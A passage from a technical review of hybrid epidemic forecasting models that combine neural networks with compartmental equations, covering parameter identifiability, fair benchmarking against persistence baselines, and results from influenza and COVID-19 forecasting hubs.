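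The researchers trained a PINN on this reconstructed series to match the numbers of both susceptible people and cases. They fixed the infectious period at two weeks and let β follow a yearly cycle. For comparison, they trained another PINN that estimated the susceptible population as a set of free parameters. They trained each version 100 times and averaged the forecasts.

| Forecast for London, 52 two-week steps ahead | MAE | Correlation with observed cases | Estimated R0 |
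|---|---|---|---|
| PINN with free susceptible numbers | 531 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| PINN with TSIR reconstruction | 380 | 0.88 | 26.8 |

The reconstruction cut the two-year forecast error by 29% and raised R0 from 5.7 to 26.8, close to earlier estimates for measles in London. When a disease persists for decades, R_t averages about 1, so the susceptible share of the population is roughly 1/R0. That is about 18% of London for an R0 of 5.7 and under 4% for an R0 of 26.8. Without the birth records, the network could fit the cases with too many susceptible people and too little transmission.

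This is strong evidence that the missing compartment mattered, but it comes from one city with exceptionally regular epidemics. The method also produces no uncertainty intervals for its forecasts or parameters. For a new disease, a few months of birth data are almost no help in estimating susceptibility. For influenza, waning immunity and new strains also make people susceptible, so births alone are not enough to estimate it.

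The same study includes a neural network forecaster with no epidemic equations. It learned from roughly 450,000 case counts, covering 1,452 cities and towns over about 12 years. Its inputs were births, population, one to five years of past cases, and recent cases in nearby towns and the seven largest cities. TSIR did about as well as the network in large cities when forecasting one or two steps ahead, but the network was better in small towns. The network's lead grew for forecasts beyond about two months, especially in larger places.

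With this much data, a network can do without the mechanistic prior. Births and several years of past cases also contain much of the information that TSIR uses to reconstruct the number of susceptible people, so the network could learn the relationship from them. However, the comparison favours the network, which had data from other towns, while each TSIR model used only one town's records. The researchers also chose the network's settings by their error on the test period. When they trained it only on data from before 1948, it captured the change from yearly to two-yearly epidemics up to four steps ahead but predicted the size of outbreaks poorly.

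### Fixing, measuring and reporting the unknowns

For most diseases, the easiest way to separate β from γ is to take the infectious period, 1/γ, from clinical studies. Early growth then determines β, although any error in γ carries over to it. With growth of 0.25 per day, an infectious period of three to five days gives an R0 between 1.75 and 2.25.

For Ebola, *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola* cites a latent period of 8 to 12 days and an infectious period of 5 to 9 days, and finds that even with these ranges, a given growth rate does not determine R0. In a plain SEIR model, R0 is (1 + growth rate × latent period) × (1 + growth rate × infectious period). At a growth rate of 3% a day, the cited ranges give an R0 anywhere from about 1.4 to 1.7, before counting infections from people who have died.

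Narrow search ranges can also make a method look better at estimating parameters than it is. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (Engsig-Karup, 2026) reviews a set of PINNs for eleven disease models that typically needed search ranges within 1% to 10% of the published values. Estimates from such narrow ranges will be close to the published values whatever the data contain.

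A survey can supply a missing quantity directly. For example, a serological survey tests blood for antibodies to estimate how many people are already immune. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics in a population of 10,000 and sampled 1,000 people in each. They used the sample either to measure immunity at the start of the epidemic or to check, at its peak, what share of the infectious people in the sample had been reported. The table gives the average estimates and their standard deviations.

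| Survey | R0 (true value 1.9) | Infections reported (40%) | Prior immunity (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity at the start | 1.88 ± 0.09 | 43% ± 4% | 30% ± 1.5% |
| Reporting at the peak | 1.82 ± 0.29 | 41% ± 3% | 27% ± 9% |

The immunity survey gave a much more precise estimate of R0, partly because 30% of the population was immune, while relatively few people in the sample were infectious at the peak. But Bergström and colleagues also used the final size of each epidemic, which a forecaster doesn't have, and they assumed a constant reporting fraction. If reporting changes, they expect repeated surveys to be necessary.

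Additional data help when they measure something new. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* finds that observing more compartments makes every parameter of an SEIR model practically identifiable. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that counts of infectious and recovered people greatly improve estimates of how fast people become infectious and recover. Hospital admissions are less useful if they are a constant, unknown fraction of infections, because they repeat the shape of the case curve and add another unknown.

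Data from a second outbreak can narrow parameter estimates more than a longer record of the first. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* tests this on a simulated SIR epidemic in which only infections are observed and a small neural network supplies β(t). With 60 measurements from one outbreak, the widest confidence interval among the model's parameters was 1,757% of the estimate. Extending the record to 80 measurements reduced this to 474%. Splitting 80 measurements between two outbreaks that started with different numbers of susceptible and infectious people reduced it to 17%. However, both simulated outbreaks followed the same β(t), which would rarely be true of outbreaks in two real cities.

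When the data cannot fully determine a parameter, a forecaster can report a range for it. Karami and colleagues propose an index of the range's width, the base-10 logarithm of its upper end divided by its lower end, so a value of 1 means a tenfold range. They caution that a narrow interval may still miss the true value too often. To correct for this, Engsig-Karup simulates many epidemics with known parameters, applies the same estimator to each, and widens the intervals until they contain the true values at the intended rate. In tests, the 90% intervals contained all of a model's parameters together 87% to 92% of the time. The method does not account for sources of error missing from the simulations, such as a wrong epidemic model.

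Separate ranges for each parameter can mislead a forecaster. If β lies between 0.5 and 0.75 and γ between 0.25 and 0.5, the ranges allow a daily growth rate anywhere from 0 to 0.5, even if the data fix it at 0.25. Keeping whole sets of parameters that fit the data and running each set forward is better. The forecasts will agree for the next week or two and then spread out towards the peak.

### Accurate forecasts from wrong rates

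Accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a model's rates are right. In the simulated SIR test with two outbreaks, a conventional hybrid with a larger network matched the infection curves to within 1.1%, including an outbreak outside its training data, but its transmission rate β(t) was off by 20%. The smaller network's β(t) was off by only 0.16%. Network size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the conventional method was also tried with a network of the smaller size, so the fitting procedure must have mattered too.

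EpiNode had the lowest forecast error of the models that Su and colleagues compared on simulated SIRS epidemics with varying rates, but it did not reliably estimate those rates. Its estimates moved in the same direction as the true rates 67% of the time for transmission, 51% for recovery and 41% for loss of immunity, while guessing would be right half the time. The PINN in the California study had a similar weakness.

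Wrong rates may not harm a forecast of next month's admissions as long as their errors continue to cancel out. The same rates may mislead a health agency deciding whether to vaccinate or close schools, because these measures change the number of susceptible people or the transmission rate, and the errors may then stop cancelling.

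## Tests against plain epidemic models and naive forecasts

A hybrid forecaster's low error can come from its neural network, its epidemic equations or an easy test. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the hybrid with several other forecasting methods, giving each the same information and the same task.

### What a fair test needs

| Competitor | What the comparison measures |
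|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | Whether the forecast is better than using no model |
| Tuned compartmental model | What the network adds |
| Same network without the equations | What the equations add |
| Last year's season repeated, for seasonal diseases | What the whole system adds to the calendar |

The compartmental model used for comparison has to be a good one. A model with constant rates is easy to beat over a long outbreak, but GISST, whose rates vary smoothly, beat the PINN on cases and deaths in California. More data can also strengthen a plain model. *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* (2026) used eight influenza seasons in North Carolina to compare two ways of improving a mechanistic-statistical forecaster: adding biological detail and adding data such as emergency department visits. As the title indicates, the added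 data could substitute for the added detail.

Every forecasting method in a comparison should use only the figures that were available on the forecast date, before later revisions. Many studies instead train on the first part of a record and test on the rest. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) object in *SpatialEpiBench* that such splits do not reflect real-time forecasting. A health agency receives new counts every week and can refit its model each time, so a realistic test repeats the fitting and forecasting each week.

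A fair comparison also requires the same forecast horizon for every model. If admissions grow by 20% a week, a persistence forecast is 17% too low after one week and 52% too low after four. Forecasting one week ahead is therefore much easier than forecasting four weeks ahead, whatever the method.

Developers usually put more effort into tuning their own model than into tuning its competitors. In the EpiNode benchmark, the competitors ran with default settings. In the measles study, the network's settings were chosen by their error on the test period. Tuning every model equally on separate validation data would remove both advantages.

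A test should score the prediction intervals as well as the medians, and cover several waves. Twenty weekly forecasts of one wave cover only one peak, so a model that happens to suit that peak can look better than it is.

### A PINN and a stochastic model with the same equations

Rama and colleagues meet several of these conditions. They built a PINN and a stochastic model around the same SEIRD equations, with 16 age groups and UK data on contacts between them. Both models keep transmission constant and use fixed values for the latent period, the infectious period and each age group's risk of death. Each week, both models re-estimate R0 from the counts so far, giving recent weeks more weight, and forecast the next four weeks.

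The PINN is a larger version of SIR-INN, with about 50,000 weights. It learned the solutions of the equations for 1,089 combinations of R0 and the delay in reporting deaths. For each forecast, Rama and colleagues ran 100 MCMC chains and kept the one that best matched past weeks.

In the stochastic model, infections and recoveries are random events, so two runs with the same parameters give different epidemics. Rama and colleagues fitted it by approximate Bayesian computation, which needs only simulations and a measure of distance from the data:

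```
draw R0 and the starting conditions from their allowed ranges
simulate an epidemic and compare it with the observed counts
keep the draw if the two are close enough
repeat for ten rounds, with a stricter limit in each round
    and new draws near the ones kept before
extend the 1,000 simulations kept in the last round into the future
```

The first tests used simulated waves with an R0 of 1.5 or 2. The table gives results over all four horizons, with errors relative to the persistence baseline.

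| Wave | Forecaster | MAE | WIS | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 = 1.5 | PINN | 0.23 | 0.22 | 34% | 55% |
| R0 = 1.5 | Stochastic model | 0.19 | 0.19 | 81% | 100% |
| R0 = 1.5 | Persistence | 1 | 1 | 33% | 58% |
| R0 = 2 | PINN | 0.13 | 0.13 | 21% | 32% |
| R0 = 2 | Stochastic model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 96% | 100% |
| R0 = 2 | Persistence | 1 | 1 | 41% | 59% |

Both models had errors 72% to 91% lower than the baseline's across the four error scores. The stochastic model's errors were 14% to 28% lower than the PINN's. Its advantage was largest for one-week forecasts and had mostly disappeared for four-week forecasts in the slower wave, where the PINN had a slightly lower WIS.

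Persistence was easy to beat here because, with an R0 of 2 and these latent and infectious periods, early infections multiply by about 2.6 each week, or more than fortyfold in four weeks. The simulated data came from the equations that both models assume, so neither model was misspecified.

The stochastic model had another small advantage. It was given the start date, and it divides the first infections among age groups and disease stages by the same rule as the simulated outbreaks. The PINN was trained only on outbreaks that begin with one infectious person in each age group, and it had to estimate where the observed weeks fell on the curve. The PINN still estimated R0 more accurately when given the complete wave, with errors of 0.1% and 1.1%, compared with 1.0% and 2.0% for the stochastic model.

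### Why the PINN's intervals were too narrow

The PINN's 90% intervals contained only 55% and 32% of the simulated observations. The intervals account for uncertainty about R0 and the wave's timing, but not for noise in the future counts.

In these simulations, large counts scatter by about 10% around the true curve, so a 90% interval has to extend about 16% on either side. If uncertainty about the parameters produces an interval of only ±5%, it will contain about 37% of the counts. Adding a random draw of reporting noise to each forecast curve would fix this part of the problem. As in SIR-INN, assuming Poisson noise probably narrows the intervals further.

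The stochastic model's intervals were too wide. They account for the randomness of transmission as well as uncertainty about the parameters, and its 90% intervals contained every observation. Early in a wave, the upper limit of a long-range interval could be four to six times the observed count. Even so, the model's WIS was lower than the PINN's, because its medians were closer and it incurred no penalty for observations outside its intervals.

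With stronger noise, the stochastic model still had lower overall errors. Coverage of the PINN's 90% intervals rose to 59% and 51%, which Rama and colleagues call surprising. They drew the noise only once for each wave, so the rise could be partly due to chance. Repeating the test with a hundred draws would show how much chance contributed.

### London's first COVID-19 wave

Rama and colleagues then ran the same procedure on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London, starting with the data up to the week of 15 March 2020. Both models now also had to estimate the delay between a death and its official report.

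The ranking of the two models reversed, with the PINN's errors 29% to 41% lower than the stochastic model's. Both did worse than the persistence baseline, which repeats the last weekly count. Depending on the score, the PINN's errors were about 2.5 to 2.9 times the baseline's, and the stochastic model's were 3.6 to 5.0 times.

The table gives the WIS relative to persistence at each horizon for the main test and a second test in which the models used only the latest five weeks of data.

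| Weeks ahead | PINN, all data | PINN, five weeks | Stochastic, all data | Stochastic, five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.43 | 2.11 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 1.78 | 3.04 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 2.24 | 4.22 | 4.23 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 2.87 | 5.02 | 5.02 |

Neither model included the lockdown or people's changes in behaviour. The UK lockdown began on 23 March, but London's weekly deaths kept rising for about three weeks, until the week of 12 April, because deaths occur and are reported some weeks after infection. The models projected that growth forward although transmission had already fallen. Around the peak, their forecasts were about twice the observed deaths at one week ahead and four to seven times the observed deaths at three and four weeks ahead.

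If transmission is constant, a wave in these equations can end only because fewer people remain susceptible. By the last round in July, both models estimated R0 at about 1.6 and R_t at about 0.74, which implies that about 55% of Londoners had caught the disease. Surveys that spring and summer found antibodies in less than 20%.

Absolute error penalizes a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor. If 500 people die in a week, a forecast four times too high misses by 1,500, while one four times too low misses by 375. Persistence is always too low while deaths are rising, so its error cannot exceed the actual count. A score based on the logarithm of the counts would penalize both mistakes equally and would probably narrow the gap between persistence and the two models.

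### Why did the PINN do better in London?

Rama and colleagues suggest that the PINN may have some flexibility to follow an epidemic that departs from the assumed equations, but its design gives a reason to doubt this. Its weights stayed fixed after the initial training. In London, only R0, the reporting delay and the position in time could change, and for any choice of these the PINN returned a close copy of the solver's curve.

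The two models also treat the reporting delay differently. In the stochastic model, every death appears in the data after the same number of days. In the PINN's equations, a fixed share of the unreported deaths appears each day, so some take much longer than average. This spreads each wave of reported deaths over more weeks, which lowers its peak and slows its decline. With an average delay of 21 days, for example, reported deaths cannot fall by more than 28% a week.

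The forecasts differed in this way. During the growth phase and around the peak, both models forecast far too many deaths, but the PINN forecast fewer than the stochastic model. After the peak, the PINN forecast a slower decline than the stochastic model, whose medians were closer to the data. The simulated tests used new infections instead of deaths, so the delay did not affect them. The delay may therefore explain some of the reversal. Giving both models the same delay would test this.

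How the models were fitted could also matter. Fitting to only the last five weeks cut the PINN's overall WIS from 2.63 to 2.21 but barely changed the stochastic model's. It also raised the coverage of the PINN's 90% intervals from 39% to 62%, while the stochastic model's fell from 44% to 36%. Older weeks describe transmission before the lockdown, so dropping them should help a model with a constant R0. But Rama and colleagues also weighted the five weeks equally, whereas the main test gave the latest weeks more weight, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

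In London, unlike in the simulations, the intervals missed the observed values mainly because they were centred on the wrong values. Some intervals were already wide, and adding 10% reporting noise would not have widened them enough to make up for a median several times too high.

The result is also based on very little data. Only four of the 18 forecast rounds came before the week in which deaths peaked, and the largest errors occurred around that week. The death figures came from a file downloaded in 2026, which would include any later corrections. The test does not include a network without equations or a compartmental model with a changing transmission rate. It compares two simple versions of these methods under similar conditions, and a tuned model of either type might have beaten persistence.

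### An unequal test in four countries

Persistence can also score best because a test favours it. *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches* (Satwani and Mishra, 2026) compared five methods on daily COVID-19 cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan. The methods were trained on data up to 29 July 2022 and tested on the following 223 days.

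The SEIR model has a transmission rate β(t) that can change smoothly during training and then stays at its last value. One hybrid uses machine learning to predict β(t), and the other to predict the SEIR model's error. The model without equations is a random forest, and none of the machine learning models is a neural network.

| RMSE, cases per day | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
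| SEIR | 5,699 | 32,581 | 19,065 | 90,191 |
| SEIR with learned β(t) | 5,699 | 32,670 | 19,067 | 90,027 |
| SEIR with learned residual | 4,958 | 31,252 | 18,532 | 89,435 |
| Random forest | 6,142 | 34,355 | 8,480 | 98,502 |
| Persistence, one day ahead | 430 | 3,328 | 1,733 | 4,753 |

Learning β(t) changed the RMSE by less than 0.3% in every country, probably because the learner's inputs included past values of R_t, which Satwani and Mishra define as β(t)/γ with γ held constant. The learner therefore received rescaled past values of β(t) and could do well in training by copying them. β(t) stopped changing at the end of the training period, so this input did too.

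Residual learning cut the RMSE by about 1% in Japan, 3% in Italy, 4% in the United States and 13% in India. But in India it raised the MAE by 40%, from 3,122 to 4,377 cases a day. The SEIR model's percentage error of 100% there shows that it had forecast almost no cases. A correction of several thousand cases a day would reduce the error in the busiest weeks, which dominate the RMSE, but increase it on the many quiet days.

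These are all very poor forecasts. In every country, a flat line at the average of the test period would have had a lower RMSE than the SEIR model or either hybrid, though a forecaster could not have known that average in advance. The SEIR model has no route from recovered back to susceptible, so it cannot produce a wave of reinfections, however well a learner sets β(t).

The SEIR model nevertheless had a peak-timing error of zero days in India. Its forecast had no real peak, so the error was probably zero only because the observed and modelled series were both highest at the start of the test period.

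### What the persistence forecast knew

The persistence forecast's error was roughly a tenth of the SEIR model's or less in every country, but the two had different horizons. Persistence received the previous day's value throughout the test, so it always forecast one day ahead. The SEIR model ran for 223 days without new data, with an average horizon of 112 days. Satwani and Mishra report that persistence was significantly better in every comparison, but a significance test cannot correct for the difference in horizon. A fair baseline would have used the value for 29 July 2022 as the forecast for every day of the test. Alternatively, Satwani and Mishra could have refitted every model each week and compared the forecasts at the same horizon.

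The smoothing gave persistence another advantage. Satwani and Mishra replaced each daily count with a centred seven-day average, which includes the three days before it and the three days after:

```
smoothed value for day t      =  average of days t−3 to t+3
persistence forecast for t    =  smoothed value for day t−1
                              =  average of days t−4 to t+2
forecast error                =  [count on day t+3 − count on day t−4] / 7
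```

The "previous" value therefore includes the counts for the day being forecast and the two days after it, which is another form of information leakage.

A forecaster working at the end of day t−1 could calculate centred averages only up to day t−4. If cases are growing by 5% a day, repeating the day t−4 average gives a forecast 18% too low, compared with 5% for the version in the test. The error from random daily noise also doubles.

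Networks have the same problem if their latest input is a centred seven-day average, because that average includes counts from the next three days. This can make forecasts a few days ahead look excellent, but it improves four-week forecasts much less. A trailing average avoids the leak because it uses only the current day and the six before it. It still makes the target smoother than the reported counts, so errors on averaged data are not comparable with errors on reported counts.

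The study still provides some evidence that adding a learner did little to correct a transmission rate that was months out of date. Both hybrids started from the same fitted SEIR model, and neither predicted new waves.

### Results from forecasting hubs

Forecasting hubs avoid most of these problems. Teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes occur, so they can't tune them to the test period or use later revisions of the data. The forecasts share a common format and cover the same horizons, and the organizers score them together.

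In FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting programme, a persistence baseline did better than nine of the 28 models with enough forecasts, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. The programme's ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts, did better than all of them except UMass-flusion, which combines several sources of data. But even the ensemble forecast turning points poorly. Its 50% intervals missed the national rise in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024.

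*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid entries. No type was consistently best. Up to 2019–20, when the target was influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones, but there was no consistent difference after the programme switched to hospital admissions. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, so experience with the data may matter as much as choice of method.

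These categories only roughly identify hybrid forecasters, meaning those that combine a compartmental model with a neural network. In its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC classified models by words in their descriptions, counting "SEIR" as mechanistic and "Bayesian" as artificial intelligence or machine learning. A compartmental model fitted by Bayesian methods would have received both labels even if it contained no neural network.

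There are few live results for identifiable neural hybrids. In the test of Mantis on early COVID-19 deaths, described earlier, DeepGLEAM beat the persistence forecast but not the CDC ensemble. SIR-INN ranked fifth among Italy's influenza models, but in a comparison made after the season.

A model's rank can also vary widely by season and by score. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports the FluSight results of Influpaint, a neural network that fills in the future weeks of a season. In 2023–24, it ranked 20th of 27 models, with a WIS 10% worse than the baseline's. In 2024–25, it ranked first of 36 on average WIS but eleventh on WIS relative to the baseline.

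An invented example with two states shows how this can happen. The last column is the geometric mean, across the two states, of the model's WIS divided by the baseline's.

| | WIS, large state | WIS, small state | Average WIS | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| Model A | 140 | 2.4 | 71 | 0.92 |
| Model B | 160 | 1.4 | 81 | 0.75 |

Model A has the better average because it does well in the large state, although it does worse than persistence in the small one. Model B has the better relative score because it improves on persistence in both. Model A may be more useful for national planning, while a small state's health department would prefer model B.

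Rankings also depend on which forecasts are included. In its *season summary 2025*, the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University found that a different model, PSI-PROF, had the lowest average WIS for influenza, at 128.6, compared with 140.8 for the FluSight ensemble. Influpaint's reported average was 97.9, so the two evaluations evidently used different sets of weeks, places or models. For COVID-19, Delphi found that the ensemble had the lowest WIS. Most influenza models' 95% intervals were too narrow, so the PINN's overconfidence in the tests by Rama and colleagues is an extreme case of a common problem.

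Results from Europe are similar. RespiCast, run by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, collects forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection for 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat persistence and the individual models in most countries and rounds, though its intervals also tended to be too narrow. It did worse in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, the data were noisier or reports arrived late.

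*Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the general forecasting network of that name, pretrained and given no additional training for the task, beat the RespiCast ensemble at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infection. This is a demanding comparison because the ensemble includes compartmental models. However, RespiCast's teams forecast in real time, while the network was tested later, so the comparison is fair only if the network received the data as they stood at each forecast date.

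Forecasting hubs can test models only on outbreaks that happen. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) compared 14 models and six ensembles on 324 simulated outbreaks with different diseases and public health responses. Accuracy depended on how fast the disease was spreading at the time of the forecast. Mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones at a 14-day horizon than at a 7-day horizon. A single ranking averaged over all horizons and phases would hide such a change.

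The current influenza season may provide a more direct test. The November 2026 forecasts published by CDC include two from the Complex Intelligence Lab, Xi_lab-GLEAM_AI and Xi_lab-GLEAM_AI_hybrid. If they differ only in how they combine GLEAM with a learned model, the difference between their end-of-season scores will measure the effect of that choice on real-time forecasts.
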